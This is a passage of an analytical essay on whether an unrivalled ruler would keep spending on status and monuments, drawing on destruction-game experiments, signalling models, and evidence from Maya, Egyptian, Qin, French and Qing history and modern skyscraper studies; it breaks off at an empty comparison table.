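None of these people had a lead as large as a ruler's. In *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences*, Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen (2011) let people pay 10 points to destroy 50 of a partner's, from positions that ranged from far behind to far ahead. Someone with 600 points, for example, could pay 10, worth €1.25, to leave a partner who had 50 with nothing. Among people who decided from both sides, 26 destroyed more often when they were ahead and 12 when they were behind. At least a third of those who were far ahead destroyed their partner's points.

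People were also especially likely to burn when they and their partner had 50 points each. Burning changed who was ahead only in this case, since someone with 50 points against a partner's 100 would still trail 40 to 50 after burning. A desire for higher rank can explain why tied people burned, but not why people with twelve times as much as their partner did too. Those people may have wanted a larger lead or enjoyed doing harm.

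The pattern reversed when Abbink and colleagues described the same outcomes differently. Other participants could accept 10 points for themselves and 50 for their partner, or refuse both. They refused more often when they were behind than when they were ahead. This is somewhat reassuring, because a ruler would usually hold subjects down by denying them new gains. But these participants also gave up 10 points by refusing, while a ruler might have nothing to gain from the subjects' growth.

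### A ceiling on everyone else

Suppose the economy could give every subject a living standard a thousand times today's, but the ruler, who wants to stay far ahead, allows only ten times. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of living standards, each subject loses ln 1,000 − ln 10, or about 4.6, which is as much as a person would lose if their living standard fell to a hundredth of what it was. The ruler spends nothing on this apart from enforcement, so a budget of the ruler's spending on status would show almost none of the loss.

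The loss would also grow. If subjects could otherwise get richer by 2 percent a year, a ceiling at today's level would leave them after a century with a seventh of what they could have had, and after five centuries with about a 20,000th. The ruler would not have to spend any more to keep the ceiling in place.

How much the subjects could have depends on what the ruler wants. A ruler who only wants to be first can let them have almost anything. If the ruler had a billion times the wealth of the richest subject, that subject's wealth could grow a millionfold and the ruler would still be a thousand times richer. A ruler who wants to keep a particular ratio between their wealth and the subjects' can let the subjects' wealth grow only as fast as their own. A ruler who always prefers a higher ratio may never find the subjects poor enough.

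These ceilings take away things that subjects could have had without displacing the ruler. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, distinguishes goods whose value is affected by relative position from goods that are themselves positions, such as coming first in a race. Growth could give subjects better health, larger homes and more education while the ruler kept first place, so a ruler who wanted only first place would have no need to prevent these gains.

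A ceiling on wealth might also leave subjects with fewer ways to win status among themselves, even in fields the ruler does not care about. Freiman argues that people seek status in many separate fields, so a philosopher does not lose self-respect because a doctor publishes more medical papers. A ruler who cares about palaces could therefore leave philosophers, athletes and musicians alone. But Freiman adds that many of these fields depend on wealth, since people need laboratories, universities and film studios to excel in them.

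The ruler might also find it easy to avoid blame. In the original joy-of-destruction game, which Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) introduced in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, players could destroy a partner's money for free. Jeon and Mago report that people did so 8.5 percent of the time when the partner would know who was responsible, but nearly 40 percent when the loss could have been due to chance. The ruler's subjects might not know that the ruler was withholding a better life if they had never had one. Sharing the decision could have a similar effect in a ruling group. In experiments by Bauer and others that Jeon and Mago describe, destruction rose from roughly 4 percent to 13 percent when people decided as part of a group.

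### Whether poor subjects are worth outranking

A ruler who held the subjects down might get less satisfaction from outranking them. Xenophon's Hiero compared ruling over private citizens to beating amateurs, and Garcia and colleagues found that people compete hardest with those close to them in rank. If the ruler wants a lead to feel like an achievement, impoverishing the subjects works against that. But the people who had 600 points and paid to destroy a partner's last 50 do not seem to have minded an unequal contest. This is only weak evidence about what a ruler would enjoy, because the stakes were small and most people in that position chose not to destroy their partner's points.

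Keeping subjects poor may also make their praise worth less, and praise from dependent subjects is worth little to begin with. People who have never seen a fine building can't say much about the ruler's palace, and people who know the ruler is keeping them poor are unlikely to admire the ruler sincerely. A ruler who wants admiration, and not only a larger lead, therefore has a reason to let the subjects prosper.

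This is a good argument against keeping subjects in poverty, but a weaker one against a ceiling. Subjects can be healthy, educated and excellent judges of architecture while living far below what the economy could provide. The ruler can also use their talents without letting them rise, as Louis did when he imprisoned Fouquet and employed his architect. A ruler who wants both admiration and a lead might therefore choose a comfortable ceiling over a harsh one. The ruler could raise it later while giving up little, but that would not help subjects who had already lived and died under it.

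## Monuments as signals to challengers and subjects

A ruler may also build a tower as a costly signal to deter invasion or rebellion. Spending on such signals should fall once the ruler has no peers, but how far it falls depends on how dangerous the subjects still are and on what makes a display of strength believable.

### When a display of strength is believable

Any ruler can claim to be strong, so the claim alone tells a challenger nothing. A costly signal is more convincing because bluffing with it doesn't pay. Suppose that some rulers are strong and others weak, and that challengers can't see which is which. They attack rulers they believe to be weak and leave the others alone. A tower will convince them if it meets two conditions:

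- A strong ruler gains more from scaring off challengers than the tower costs.
- A weak ruler who built the same tower would lose more by building it than they gained from the bluff.

Both can be true if building is a greater sacrifice for the weak ruler, who has less money and fewer workers and may have to take them from the army.

Suppose keeping the throne is worth 100 to any ruler, weak or strong, and each metre of tower costs a weak ruler 1 and a strong ruler 0.25. The most likely challenger, a neighbouring king, has a 60 percent chance of overthrowing a weak ruler and a 30 percent chance of overthrowing a strong one. A successful bluff would save a weak ruler an expected loss of 60, making it worthwhile to copy any tower of up to 60 metres. A strong ruler therefore has to build slightly higher, which costs about 15 but prevents an expected loss of 30.

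The table shows what happens if the most likely challenger is weaker, assuming a strong ruler is always half as likely to lose as a weak one.

| Likeliest challenger | Chance of beating a weak ruler | Height the strong ruler needs | Cost to the strong ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring king | 60% | just over 60 metres | 15 |
| A rebellious governor | 20% | just over 20 metres | 5 |
| A few palace plotters | 1% | just over 1 metre | 0.25 |
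| Nobody | 0% | none | 0 |

In general, the necessary height is *pV*/*c*, where *p* is the challenger's chance against a weak ruler, *V* is the value of the throne, and *c* is the weak ruler's cost per metre. If the strong ruler's cost per metre is *d*, the tower costs the strong ruler *pVd*/*c*, which is smaller the more easily the strong ruler can build than an impostor could. If *d* were a thousandth of *c*, deterring even the neighbouring king would cost only 0.06. An extremely powerful ruler might therefore need to give up very little for safety, even while a dangerous challenger remained.

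Economic growth can make monuments much bigger without taking a larger share of what the ruler has. If machines made building a hundred times cheaper for everyone, a weak ruler could afford to copy a tower of 6,000 metres, so the strong ruler would have to build higher, but the sacrifice would still be 15.

The example works only if challengers can't observe strength directly. If everyone can already see that the ruler controls all the weapons, a tower adds nothing. The tower must also display the right kind of strength. One of Hobbes's secret plotters will probably care more about the ruler's guards than about how much stone the ruler can move. A ruler whose only enemies are plotters might do better to spend on guards and publicize them.

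If the danger lasts, a ruler may have to keep building to deter people, because a fifty-year-old tower shows only that somebody was strong fifty years ago.

### Trigger's argument about wasted labour

In 1990 the archaeologist Bruce Trigger used a similar idea to explain why so many early civilisations built on a vast scale. *The Birth of Architecture* (Bradley 2001) summarises his argument. People generally avoid doing more work than a task requires, which Trigger called the principle of least effort. A large temple or tomb plainly breaks this principle, so everyone who sees it can tell that somebody could make a great many people do unnecessary work. Trigger regarded control of energy as "the most fundamental and universally recognized measure of political power", and thought rulers reinforced their power by consuming energy where others could see it.

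A foreigner can understand such a display without knowing anything about the local gods, which may be why unrelated societies developed it. Aranyosi, who applied a Darwinian version of the theory to prehistoric Ireland, added that the audience benefits too. A challenger who would have lost avoids a fight, and a follower learns which leader to back. Onlookers therefore have a reason to pay attention, which is necessary for the signal to work.

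Bradley also describes John Cherry's argument that people build monuments when their society is becoming more complex and again when something threatens its political structure. Cherry applied this to the peak sanctuaries, or mountain shrines, of Minoan Crete. A ruler who had finished taking over and faced no threat would be in neither situation. But because the theory covers both rising states and states in trouble, it can fit almost any date unless archaeologists have separate evidence of trouble, such as burnt towns or new fortifications.

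The monuments Cherry describes also work differently from the tower in the example. Building them brings people together in a common project, and their symbolism may present the political order as approved by the gods. The ruler wants to influence the builders themselves. A ruler whose machines did all the building would gain much less from such a project, and would need it less if nobody's cooperation mattered.

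Bradley objects that general theories of this kind make little use of what archaeologists find and don't account for how varied the monuments are. From about 4000 BC, people in Britain and Ireland raised long mounds over their dead. The mounds resemble the timber longhouses of continental Europe in size, layout and orientation, although such houses had gone out of use on the continent generations earlier and had never existed in Britain or Ireland. A mound of any other shape would have displayed as much labour, so the builders seem to have chosen this one to preserve the memory of an older way of life.

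Trigger could accept this, since he granted that temples, palaces and tombs had meanings peculiar to each civilisation. A mound can impress the neighbours by its size and honour ancestors by its shape. If a monument serves several purposes, a ruler with no rivals to impress might build a smaller one but still have reason to build it.

I am more worried about circular reasoning. Colin Renfrew used the size and spacing of monuments in prehistoric Wessex, and the labour they required, to argue that chiefs governed there. Where monuments are the main evidence that powerful leaders existed, they can't also be independent evidence that powerful leaders build monuments.

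### The last dated monuments of the Maya

The Classic Maya, who lived in what is now southern Mexico and northern Central America, left better evidence. Their rulers carved dates on stone monuments in the Long Count, a calendar that counts days from a fixed starting point. Inscriptions also name kings and record wars between them, so archaeologists don't have to infer rivalry from the monuments' size.

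In 1997 the archaeologist Fraser Neiman studied the last dated monument at each of 69 Maya sites, treating monuments as wasteful advertising by competing elites. He separated the variation in the dates into a broad regional trend and local differences. He used the trend to study the collapse of Classic Maya civilisation, and it supported the view that an ecological disaster ultimately ended the building of dated monuments. The local differences offered clues about how far political competition had reached.

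Later work casts some doubt on how orderly that ending was. Ebert, Prufer and colleagues (2015), in *Terminal Long Count Dates and the Disintegration of Classic Period Maya Polities*, analysed an updated set of 89 final dates and did not find the west-to-east abandonment of large political centres that earlier researchers had proposed. Maya states seem instead to have contracted around seven core areas. In three regions, monument carving took between 24 and 127 years to end.

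If kings built mainly to answer their neighbours, we would expect neighbours to stop at about the same time, and 24 years is reasonably close. But neighbours also share droughts and enemies, which could have stopped them at similar times, and 127 years spans several reigns. The last dated monument also may not be the last building, since people can keep building without carving dates.

The larger difficulty is that a lack of rivals wasn't why these kings stopped building. If an ecological disaster ruined them, they would have stopped whether they built to deter enemies, to honour the gods or for their own pleasure. Neiman's study is therefore evidence about monuments among competing rulers, and provides little evidence about a victor at peace.

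After a defeat in 562, the Maya city of Tikal put up almost no dated monuments for about 130 years, so a gap in the record can mean that a city had lost, not that its rulers felt secure. In 695 Tikal's king defeated Calakmul, its great rival, and some of Tikal's tallest temples date from the next half-century. On the simplest signalling account, the victory should have reduced the need for them.

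Tikal still had enemies, and fought two of Calakmul's former allies in the 740s, so its rulers may have had good reason to look strong. Victory can also bring tribute and make building cheaper. In the formula above, if a victory halves the danger but cuts the cost of each metre to a quarter for anyone on the throne, the ruler needs a tower twice as tall. A building boom after a victory is therefore compatible with signalling as long as some danger remains, but would be much harder to explain this way if none did.

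### Rich graves in new states

*V. G. Childe’s archaeological theory* (World Archaeology, 2021) reports that the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe saw pyramids, Greek temples and medieval cathedrals as waste expenditure by parasitic elites. In a 1945 article surveying burials over some 50,000 years, Childe argued that grave goods in a stable society tend to become fewer and poorer over time. The great exceptions were royal tombs, which he associated with the period when a society was turning into a state.

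The royal cemetery at Ur, in what is now Iraq, shows what such a tomb could involve. In one burial pit from around 2500 BC, excavators found the bodies of 74 attendants along with gold, silver and musical instruments. If Childe's pattern is general, signalling would be a natural explanation. A new dynasty has more need than an established one to persuade people that it can hold on to power. A funeral is a good occasion for this because the dead king's heir arranges it when a challenge is most likely. A ruler who never had to hand over power would have no such occasion, and a ruling group that settled its successions peacefully might spend little on marking them.

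Childe, however, relied on a broad survey, not a count of graves from a representative sample of societies, and the pattern he described has exceptions. Tutankhamun's tomb, the richest royal burial yet found in Egypt, dates from more than 1,700 years after the country became a single state.

Archaeologists have found other reasons why graves become poorer. In Greece around the eighth century BC, people began to put fewer metal objects in graves and many more in sanctuaries, where the living could go on seeing them. Much of the display had moved, so looking only at the graves would give the false impression that it was dying out. In Anglo-Saxon England, richly furnished burial ended within a few generations of the conversion to Christianity, so a change in belief may have mattered as well as a change in politics.

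Aubrey Cannon proposed another explanation in 1989, partly from a study of nineteenth-century English gravestones. Wealthy people adopt elaborate burials, others copy them, and the wealthy then turn to simple ones because elaborate burials no longer set them apart. Grave wealth declines even though people want status as much as before. This wouldn't apply to a ruler whom nobody could afford to copy, so such a ruler might keep building elaborate tombs for longer than wealthy Victorians did.

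Childe's pattern, where it holds, fits the prediction that secure rulers build less. But the states he called stable still had neighbours, and their rulers still needed subjects to work and fight. We can only guess how far display would fall if a ruler had no neighbours and didn't need subjects.

### Skyscrapers in autocracies and democracies

Modern buildings are much easier to count. In *Leaders, Private Interests, and Socially Wasteful Projects*, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2019) studied nearly all the world's buildings taller than 150 metres. They argued that leaders of every kind may want such projects for private reasons, but autocrats can more easily get away with them. In a summary for Good Authority, a political science website, they report using 4,704 skyscrapers completed since 1900 in more than 150 countries, excluding industrial chimneys and telecommunications towers.

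They found that autocracies build more new skyscrapers than democracies, after allowing for income, population, urbanisation and revenue from oil and other natural resources. They also compared each country with itself as it became more or less democratic, and allowed for worldwide changes from year to year. This rules out the possibility that autocracies build more only because countries with a lasting fondness for towers happen to be autocratic. *Autocrats and Skyscrapers* (2017), an earlier version, also controlled for how much of the economy the state runs and reached the same result.

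A harsh autocracy builds 1.6 more skyscrapers a year on average than a strong democracy, according to Quartz's *Autocrats are more likely to build giant skyscrapers*, which reports on the earlier version. This estimated gap is more than five times the average of about 0.3 a year that each country would get if the 4,704 buildings were spread evenly over the countries and years. The Week's *Towering ambition* gives the difference as both 1.6 buildings and about 150 metres of high-rise construction a year. These can't be the same estimate, since 1.6 buildings of at least 150 metres each would add up to 240 metres or more.

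Neither number describes a typical autocracy. Most countries complete no skyscrapers in most years, while a few complete dozens. In 2016, China completed 84 of the world's 128 new buildings over 200 metres.

In democracies, the number of skyscrapers rises closely with wealth and urbanisation, as one would expect if developers build them where land is expensive. Poor or rural autocracies build about as many as rich or urban ones. Gjerløw and Knutsen also compared matched buildings and found that skyscrapers in autocracies have more unoccupied height, the distance between the highest usable floor and the top. The Burj Khalifa in Dubai has 244 metres of unoccupied height, 29 percent of its total.

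The Burj Khalifa is unusual, though. The economist Jason Barr (2021) analysed about 2,000 skyscrapers and found that unoccupied height averages only 10 percent of the total. For three quarters of the buildings it is no more than 12.5 percent, which would be 25 metres of a 200-metre tower. The averages for the United Arab Emirates and China are not far above the overall average, and the three highest are for Ethiopia, Kenya and New Zealand.

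Barr didn't compare autocracies with democracies, so this doesn't contradict the matched comparison, which could detect a consistent but modest difference. But it makes it unlikely that spires account for much of what autocrats spend. Barr also found that unoccupied height rises and falls without any long-run trend, and attributes this more to fashion than to builders trying to outdo one another. Some builders did compete, though. In New York, Walter Chrysler added a 56-metre spire to beat a building at 40 Wall Street. That was private rivalry in a democracy, so a useless spire is not in itself a sign of political insecurity.

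### Signalling, taste, patronage and weak accountability

Autocrats build more, and Gjerløw told The Week that this might be because they want a place on the international stage, or that "it could just be that they think the building is cool". Having no foreign rivals to impress would weaken the first motive but not the second.

The study's clearest evidence about causes concerns accountability. Open and critical media seem to explain part of the difference between regimes, but how strongly the legislature controls leaders does not seem to matter. The likely reason is that journalists tell voters about wasteful projects and voters punish the leaders responsible. This explains why democratic leaders hold back, but weak accountability doesn't give an autocrat a reason to want a tower.

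The ruler without rivals answers to nobody, so they would not face this restraint at all. If autocrats build out of taste, the skyscraper study therefore suggests that this ruler would build even more than they do. The absence of restraint would matter little if autocrats build to deter challengers, because this ruler would have nobody to deter.

Leaders may build some projects to enrich people whose support they need through construction contracts, regardless of how the buildings look. Robinson and Torvik (2017), in *White Elephants*, argue that a project can be politically attractive because it is inefficient. Any sensible politician might build a useful road, so a promise to build one gives its beneficiaries little reason to back a particular leader. Only a leader with a special tie to a group would build it a factory that loses money, so the group knows that its benefits depend on that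 leader staying in power.

*Why do dictators like white elephants?* (Magnani 2013) models a dictator who uses such projects to transfer resources to supporters and so gain a head start over a challenger. The dictator builds them only if they are big enough to provide a useful head start and not too inefficient. In both accounts, the spending loses its political purpose once the leader no longer needs supporters, so patronage and signalling lead to the same prediction about a completely secure ruler, though for different reasons.

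Other buildings are meant to persuade subjects that the regime deserves to rule. *Building Autocracy in the Twenty-First Century* (Müller, 2024) distinguishes three strategies that present-day autocracies use. Some combine traditional monuments with modernisation, some use architecture to define who belongs to "the real people", and some borrow subversive or countercultural ideas to give themselves a new image. A ruler who needs no one's consent has no practical use for any of this, but one who wants sincere admiration might build the same way. We therefore can't tell from a fine public building whether its builder wanted obedience or admiration.

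Comparing autocracies with democracies can't separate these motives, because autocrats differ from democratic leaders in all of them. A better test would compare autocrats with one another, or the same autocrat before and after a change in the danger they face. Researchers would need evidence of that danger other than the buildings themselves, such as a coup attempt, a border war or the death of a dangerous rival.

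| Why the ruler builds | What should happen when the danger passes |
|---|---|
| To deter challengers | Fewer new projects |
| To reward supporters | Fewer new projects, if the ruler needs those supporters less |
| For their own pleasure | As many new projects, or more if military spending falls |

Researchers would have to date a monument from the ruler's decision to build it, not from its completion. A Quartz article gave 2020 as the expected completion date for Saudi Arabia's kilometre-high Jeddah Tower, but construction stopped in 2018 and resumed only in 2025. The political dangers in the year such a tower opens may have nothing to do with why a ruler ordered it. A coup attempt or a war can also leave a ruler too poor to build, which would make it look as though danger discouraged monuments.

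Deterrence and patronage should both decline as danger does, but the details of a project can help tell them apart. A contract for an ugly warehouse in a remote province can reward an ally as well as one for a tower, but it won't impress a foreign general. If threatened rulers mostly commission things that potential challengers will see, they are probably signalling. If the contractors are always the people who could stage a coup, patronage is more likely.

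Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who led Côte d'Ivoire from independence in 1960 until his death in 1993, shows how hard it can be to tell why a real ruler built a monument. In the 1980s he built a basilica in his home town, Yamoussoukro, modelled on St Peter's in Rome but 30 metres taller. By some estimates it doubled the national debt. He was about eighty and had governed for a quarter of a century without a legal opposition party, so he doesn't seem to have needed it to deter challengers. The site and the model better fit personal taste or a rivalry with the builders of St Peter's. But falling cocoa prices had badly damaged the economy by then, and in 1990 protests forced him to allow other parties, so he may have been less secure than he looked, and may have known it.

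## What rulers spent with and without equals

One man's motive for building one basilica is hard to work out, but comparing rulers who had equals with rulers who had none may show whether equals affected what rulers spent.

A ruler's foreign equal is another ruler strong enough to threaten him or worth outshining. The kings of Egypt's pyramid age, China's First Emperor after 221 BC and the Qing emperors of the later eighteenth century had none, but Louis XIV of France had several.

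### Egypt's pyramids

Djoser built the first pyramid around 2680 BC, and less than two centuries later Menkaure built the last and smallest of the three famous ones at Giza. Egypt's kings raided Nubia and Libya in this period, but neither could have conquered Egypt, and the cities of Mesopotamia were more than a thousand kilometres away. *Size Wasn't Everything* (Jeffreys, 2009) gives the pyramid volumes below, which leave out two that Djoser's successors never finished.

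| King | Site | Volume (thousand cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Djoser | Saqqara | 330 |
| Huni or Sneferu | Meidum | 677 |
| Sneferu (Bent Pyramid) | Dahshur | 1,186 |
| Sneferu (Red Pyramid) | Dahshur | 1,678 |
| Khufu | Giza | 2,575 |
| Djedefre | Abu Rawash | 257 |
| Khafre | Giza | 2,218 |
| Menkaure | Giza | 242 |

Khufu built the largest single pyramid, but his father Sneferu used more stone in total. Sneferu's two pyramids at Dahshur contain about 2.9 million cubic metres, and if he also built the one at Meidum, his total was 3.5 million. Djedefre's pyramid may be small only because he reigned for about eight years. Menkaure's successor, Shepseskaf, built a flat-topped tomb of 43,000 cubic metres instead of a pyramid.

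Pyramids grew nearly eightfold in volume from Djoser to Khufu, and Menkaure's was less than a tenth the volume of Khufu's. Egypt had no foreign equal throughout this period, so foreign rivalry can't explain either the growth or the decline.

Two thousand years after the Great Pyramid was built, the Greek historian Herodotus claimed that 100,000 people had worked on it. In the NOVA interview *Excavating the Lost City*, the archaeologist Mark Lehner says he thinks at most 10,000 people quarried, dragged and set the stone over twenty to thirty years, and that bakers, carpenters, boatmen and scribes may have brought the total to 20,000. Many of them owed this work as a duty and went home after some weeks or months. Egypt probably had between one and two million people, so the project would have occupied 1 or 2 percent of them at any one time, though many more took a turn or supplied food. In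 Archaeology's *In the Reign of the Sun Kings* (2020), the archaeologist Miroslav Bárta guesses that a quarter of the population profited from the project.

A pyramid's volume is a poor guide to the effort spent on it. If Khufu's builders took 25 years, they laid about 100,000 cubic metres a year, and at that rate Menkaure's pyramid would have taken less than two and a half years. Yet Live Science's *Giza Secret Revealed* reports that about 10,000 people worked on Menkaure's pyramid and ate more than 4,000 pounds of meat a day. One of these estimates may be badly wrong, or Menkaure's workers may have spent most of their time on other things. Jeffreys points out that Menkaure's pyramid has far more granite in its casing than earlier pyramids. Granite is hard to cut and had to come 500 miles by river from Aswan. According to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, Khafre and Menkaure also set up many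 royal statues in their monuments.

### Why pyramids grew and then shrank

The pyramids grew partly because builders became more skilled. *On the possible use of hydraulic force*, a study of how Djoser's builders might have lifted their stones, estimates that the typical large block went from about 300 kilograms in his pyramid to more than 2.5 tons in Khafre's. Kings could also see their predecessors' pyramids and may have wanted to surpass them. Khafre's is slightly shorter than his father Khufu's but stands on higher ground, so it looks at least as tall. This let Khafre match a dead rival with less building, although no surviving text shows that he had this in mind.

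The physicist Mendelssohn (1971) suggested that the work of building the pyramids may have mattered more than providing a royal tomb, because it brought villagers from the whole country together and helped make them into one state. Lehner has a similar view of the work's effect, saying that the pyramids "helped build Egypt". A state needs founding only once, so this would help explain why Egypt built giant pyramids for only about three generations. It would also mean that their size is weaker evidence of any king's wish for status.

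Jeffreys says the common explanation for the decline is that later kings could command less labour because power was passing to the provinces. Lehner thinks the building projects contributed to this shift, since people went home from Giza and local leaders began to build big tombs of their own. Bárta emphasises money and climate, arguing that the giant pyramids nearly bankrupted Egypt and that droughts then cut harvests and taxes. The kings of the next dynasty, the Fifth, had to share authority with officials from outside the royal family.

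Those officials soon began building lavish tombs near the royal ones, in what Bárta calls "a race for status". Ptahshepses, the chief minister and son-in-law of King Niuserre, had a more spectacular tomb than members of the royal family did. The kings' pyramids were thus largest when nobody in Egypt came near the king in rank, and smaller once near-equals had appeared. A theory of rivalry would predict the reverse if only pyramids counted. But the Fifth Dynasty kings put more into decorated temples and built six temples to the sun god. Unis, whose pyramid was the smallest of the Old Kingdom, was the first to have sacred spells carved inside. The kings may have started competing through things that officials could not copy so easily, at least at first.

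Jeffreys offers the more unusual explanation that later kings built closer to the town of Memphis and so could build smaller pyramids that looked just as big. By his figures, Khufu's pyramid was 146 metres high and about 15 kilometres from where he places the early town. From there it would look as tall as a 10-millimetre mark one metre from the eye. King Sahure's, 47 metres high and 4 kilometres away, would look like a 12-millimetre mark. The explanation fits these two pyramids well, but it fails for the first big drop in size. Menkaure's pyramid stands beside Khufu's, at the same distance, and would look like a 4-millimetre mark.

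Religion changed too. The Metropolitan Museum connects changes in the royal tomb complex with the growing importance of the sun god and new ideas about kingship. Nobody can say how much each of these causes contributed, but it seems safe to say that a king can build on an enormous scale without a foreign equal to impress.

### The First Emperor

In 221 BC the king of Qin defeated the last of six rival Chinese states and had no equal left in the world he knew. Sima Qian, who wrote the main account about a century later, reports that one of the king's first acts was to ask for a better title, since the rulers he had beaten had also been kings. The title he chose, usually translated as First Emperor, cost nothing and drew on the titles of legendary sovereigns. With no living ruler left to outrank, he was apparently comparing himself with them.

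His other projects took labor and materials. According to Sima Qian, each time Qin conquered a state, the king had a copy of its palace built above his capital, Xianyang. After 221 BC he melted down weapons from all over the empire to make bells and twelve huge bronze statues. In 212 BC he began the Epang palace, whose front hall could supposedly seat 10,000 people, and set more than 700,000 convicts to work on the palace and his tomb. He had started the tomb as a boy in 246 BC, long before he defeated his rivals, but Sima Qian dates its largest workforce to the years after the victory.

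The emperor also made five long tours before he died in 210 BC, and put up stone inscriptions that praised him for ending the wars between the states. Most of the tours went to lands he had just conquered, so he may have wanted to impress people who could still rebel. On one tour, assassins attacked the wrong carriage. He was also looking for a drug that would make him immortal, and several tours took him to the coast, where magicians promised to find it.

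If 700,000 labourers came from an empire of 20 to 40 million people, these projects took roughly 2 to 3.5 percent of the population. There are good reasons to doubt the 700,000 figure. Sima Qian served the Han dynasty, which took power after Qin collapsed, and Han writers used Qin as a warning against harsh and wasteful government. He also gives the figure twice, once for the palace and tomb together and once for the tomb alone. If the true number was a tenth of that, the share was a few people in every thousand.

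Archaeologists have found both less and more than Sima Qian described. At Epang, they found an earth platform more than a kilometre long but little sign of a finished palace on it. At the tomb, they found the terracotta army, perhaps 8,000 life-sized soldiers, which he never mentions. The tomb mound is about 350 metres along each side, compared with 230 for Khufu's pyramid, although it is made of earth, not stone. Qin administrative records found elsewhere show that local officials carefully counted convict labourers, which makes a very large workforce believable but doesn't confirm its size.

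The emperor also kept fighting after his victory. Sima Qian says that he sent 300,000 men against the nomads to the north, and he sent armies into the far south as well. He had eleven years without an equal, and he seems to have built more in those years than before. Eleven years is too short to show whether he would eventually have lost interest. He was clearly not safe from his subjects, since rebellion broke out a year after his death and the dynasty had fallen by 206 BC.

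### Louis XIV

Louis XIV personally governed France from 1661 to 1715 and was at war for more than half of that time, against Spain, the Dutch, England and the Habsburg emperors. In an article for Time, Hoffman says that the palace of Versailles cost less than 2 percent of the king's tax revenue and that nearly all the rest went to the military or to old debts.

Hoffman's other essay, *How Europe Conquered the World*, states more flatly that the rest went to fighting wars. The more careful version must be closer to the truth, since Louis also had to pay for courtiers, pensions and other palaces.

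An average over a long reign also understates the busy years. In 1685 a courtier, the Marquis de Dangeau, recorded 36,000 people working in and around Versailles. Even this was only about 0.2 percent of France's roughly 20 million inhabitants.

The timing of Louis's spending is more informative than the total. He began large phases of building after the peace treaties of 1668 and 1678. In the 1680s he put tens of thousands of soldiers to work on a canal to bring river water to his fountains, but abandoned it when war broke out in 1688. The next year he had his solid silver furniture melted down to pay for the fighting. Rivals gave Louis a reason to impress, and other princes did copy Versailles, but war with them also took money and men he would have used for building. Without rivals, he could have built far more if his subjects had kept paying the same taxes.

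Hoffman argues that French and other western European rulers gained the power to tax heavily because of their wars, so it is doubtful that their subjects would have gone on paying without those wars. A French king without enemies might have been poorer and spent a larger share of his smaller budget on palaces.

### The Qing court

The Qing dynasty ruled China from 1644 to 1912. Hoffman describes China as often the dominant power in East Asia, one that few neighbours dared to challenge. The main exception was the Zunghars, a Mongol people on the steppe who fought the Qing for decades until the Qianlong emperor destroyed their state in the 1750s. Qianlong reigned until 1796, so he had almost forty years without a serious foreign rival.

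Qing taxes were low. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Was there ever a Chinese tea party?* (2011) quotes an estimate that imperial taxes took 5 percent of China's national product in the later eighteenth century, compared with 12 to 15 percent in Russia. In France, taxes took 9 to 13 percent of the value of goods produced. The same estimates put China's figure at 13 percent in 1080, when the Song dynasty faced two hostile states on its borders, which fits the idea that rivals push taxes up.

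Hoffman's comparison shows a larger gap, with French taxes per head 15 times China's. Both sets of figures can be right only if the average French person produced about six to eight times as much as the average Chinese person, which is hard to believe. Both show a difference in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

The court's budget is unusually well documented because the emperor had a separate treasury, run by the Imperial Household Department. Lai (2012), in *The Economic Significance of the Imperial Household Department in the Qianlong Period*, used the monthly accounts of its main coffer. Between 1745 and 1795, the coffer took in 68.8 million taels of silver (a tael is about 37 grams) and paid out 67.7 million. Lai puts the emperor's yearly income at about 3 percent of state taxes. That looks about right, since the coffer's average income of 1.35 million taels a year is 3.4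 percent of the 39.5 million the state collected in taxes on land, salt and trade in 1753.

According to the accounts, the household transferred 15.9 million taels to the Board of Revenue, the state treasury. If the coffer's payments include these transfers, the court used only about a million taels a year. Lai warns against reading the transfers as generosity, since much of the silver was tax that merchants had merely paid through the household.

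Some spending never passed through the coffer, and the records of two other imperial treasuries are mostly lost. A ruler can have a lavish court on a modest budget if rich subjects who need his favours pay for much of it. Salt merchants, who depended on the emperor for their monopoly, spent millions on the gardens and travelling court for his six tours of the south. Lai cites an estimate of 4.67 million taels for one set of payments, more than three years of the coffer's income.

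Qianlong's spending seems to have grown after his last strong rival was gone. Lai reports court expenses of 1 to 1.5 million taels a year before 1765 and closer to 2 million afterward. The coffer's total payments allow an average of at most about 1.6 million in the later years, so the rise was probably smaller than Lai's figures suggest. In this period Qianlong built two great temples at his summer residence in Rehe, north of Beijing, modelled on the palace of the Dalai Lama and the monastery of the Panchen Lama in Tibet. Lai links this to a windfall of more than ten million taels from an investigation of salt merchants, so Qianlong may have built more simply because he had more to spend.

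The temples were more than a private luxury, because they also had a political use. Qianlong held ceremonies there with Mongol nobles, who practised Tibetan Buddhism, as he did. Lai credits the temples with helping to keep peace with the Mongols for over a century, and contrasts them with the seven to eight million taels a year that the previous dynasty, the Ming, had spent fighting the Mongols. It is hard to know how much of that peace came from the temples and how much from the destruction of the Zunghars.

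### How long frugality lasted

The Qing emperors kept court spending fairly low partly because they believed they should. In *When the imperial household hollowed out the state* (2025), Feng writes that the early emperors contrasted their thrift with the extravagance of the Ming and held that the household should live on its own income. From 1768 to 1857 the household requested no money from the state treasury and often sent it silver. The Jiaqing emperor sent silver in the early nineteenth century even when his own income was shrinking, and the Daoguang emperor cut palace expenses, including his own, to their lowest level yet. The historian Kaske attributes Jiaqing's austerity to an ideology that treated fixed tax quotas as sacrosanct and to the cost of putting down a rebellion.

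The rule broke down when the dynasty was in trouble. In 1853 the Taiping rebels captured the region that supplied much of the household's income, and in 1857 the household began borrowing from the state. Xianfeng, then emperor, allowed this as an exception, but it became an annual grant of 300,000 taels, which rose to 600,000 and then, by the 1890s, to 1.1 million. Special occasions cost extra. The Empress Dowager Cixi's sixtieth birthday cost 5.3 million taels in 1894, the year China went to war with Japan. That was more than 6 percent of the state's annual revenue, then around 80 million taels.

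The Qing court took more from the state when it was weak and surrounded by stronger powers than when it dominated the region. Feng's explanation is that nobody could refuse. When the Board of Revenue protested in 1874 about the household's borrowing, the Tongzhi emperor replied that no deliberation was required and told it to pay at once. One could also read the increase as signalling by a threatened dynasty, but Feng's explanation is simpler. It is encouraging that the norm of thrift lasted for almost ninety years without anyone to enforce it, but it lasted only as long as the emperors chose to follow it.

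### Comparing the four

| Ruler | Equals | Main display | Estimated share | When rivals were gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
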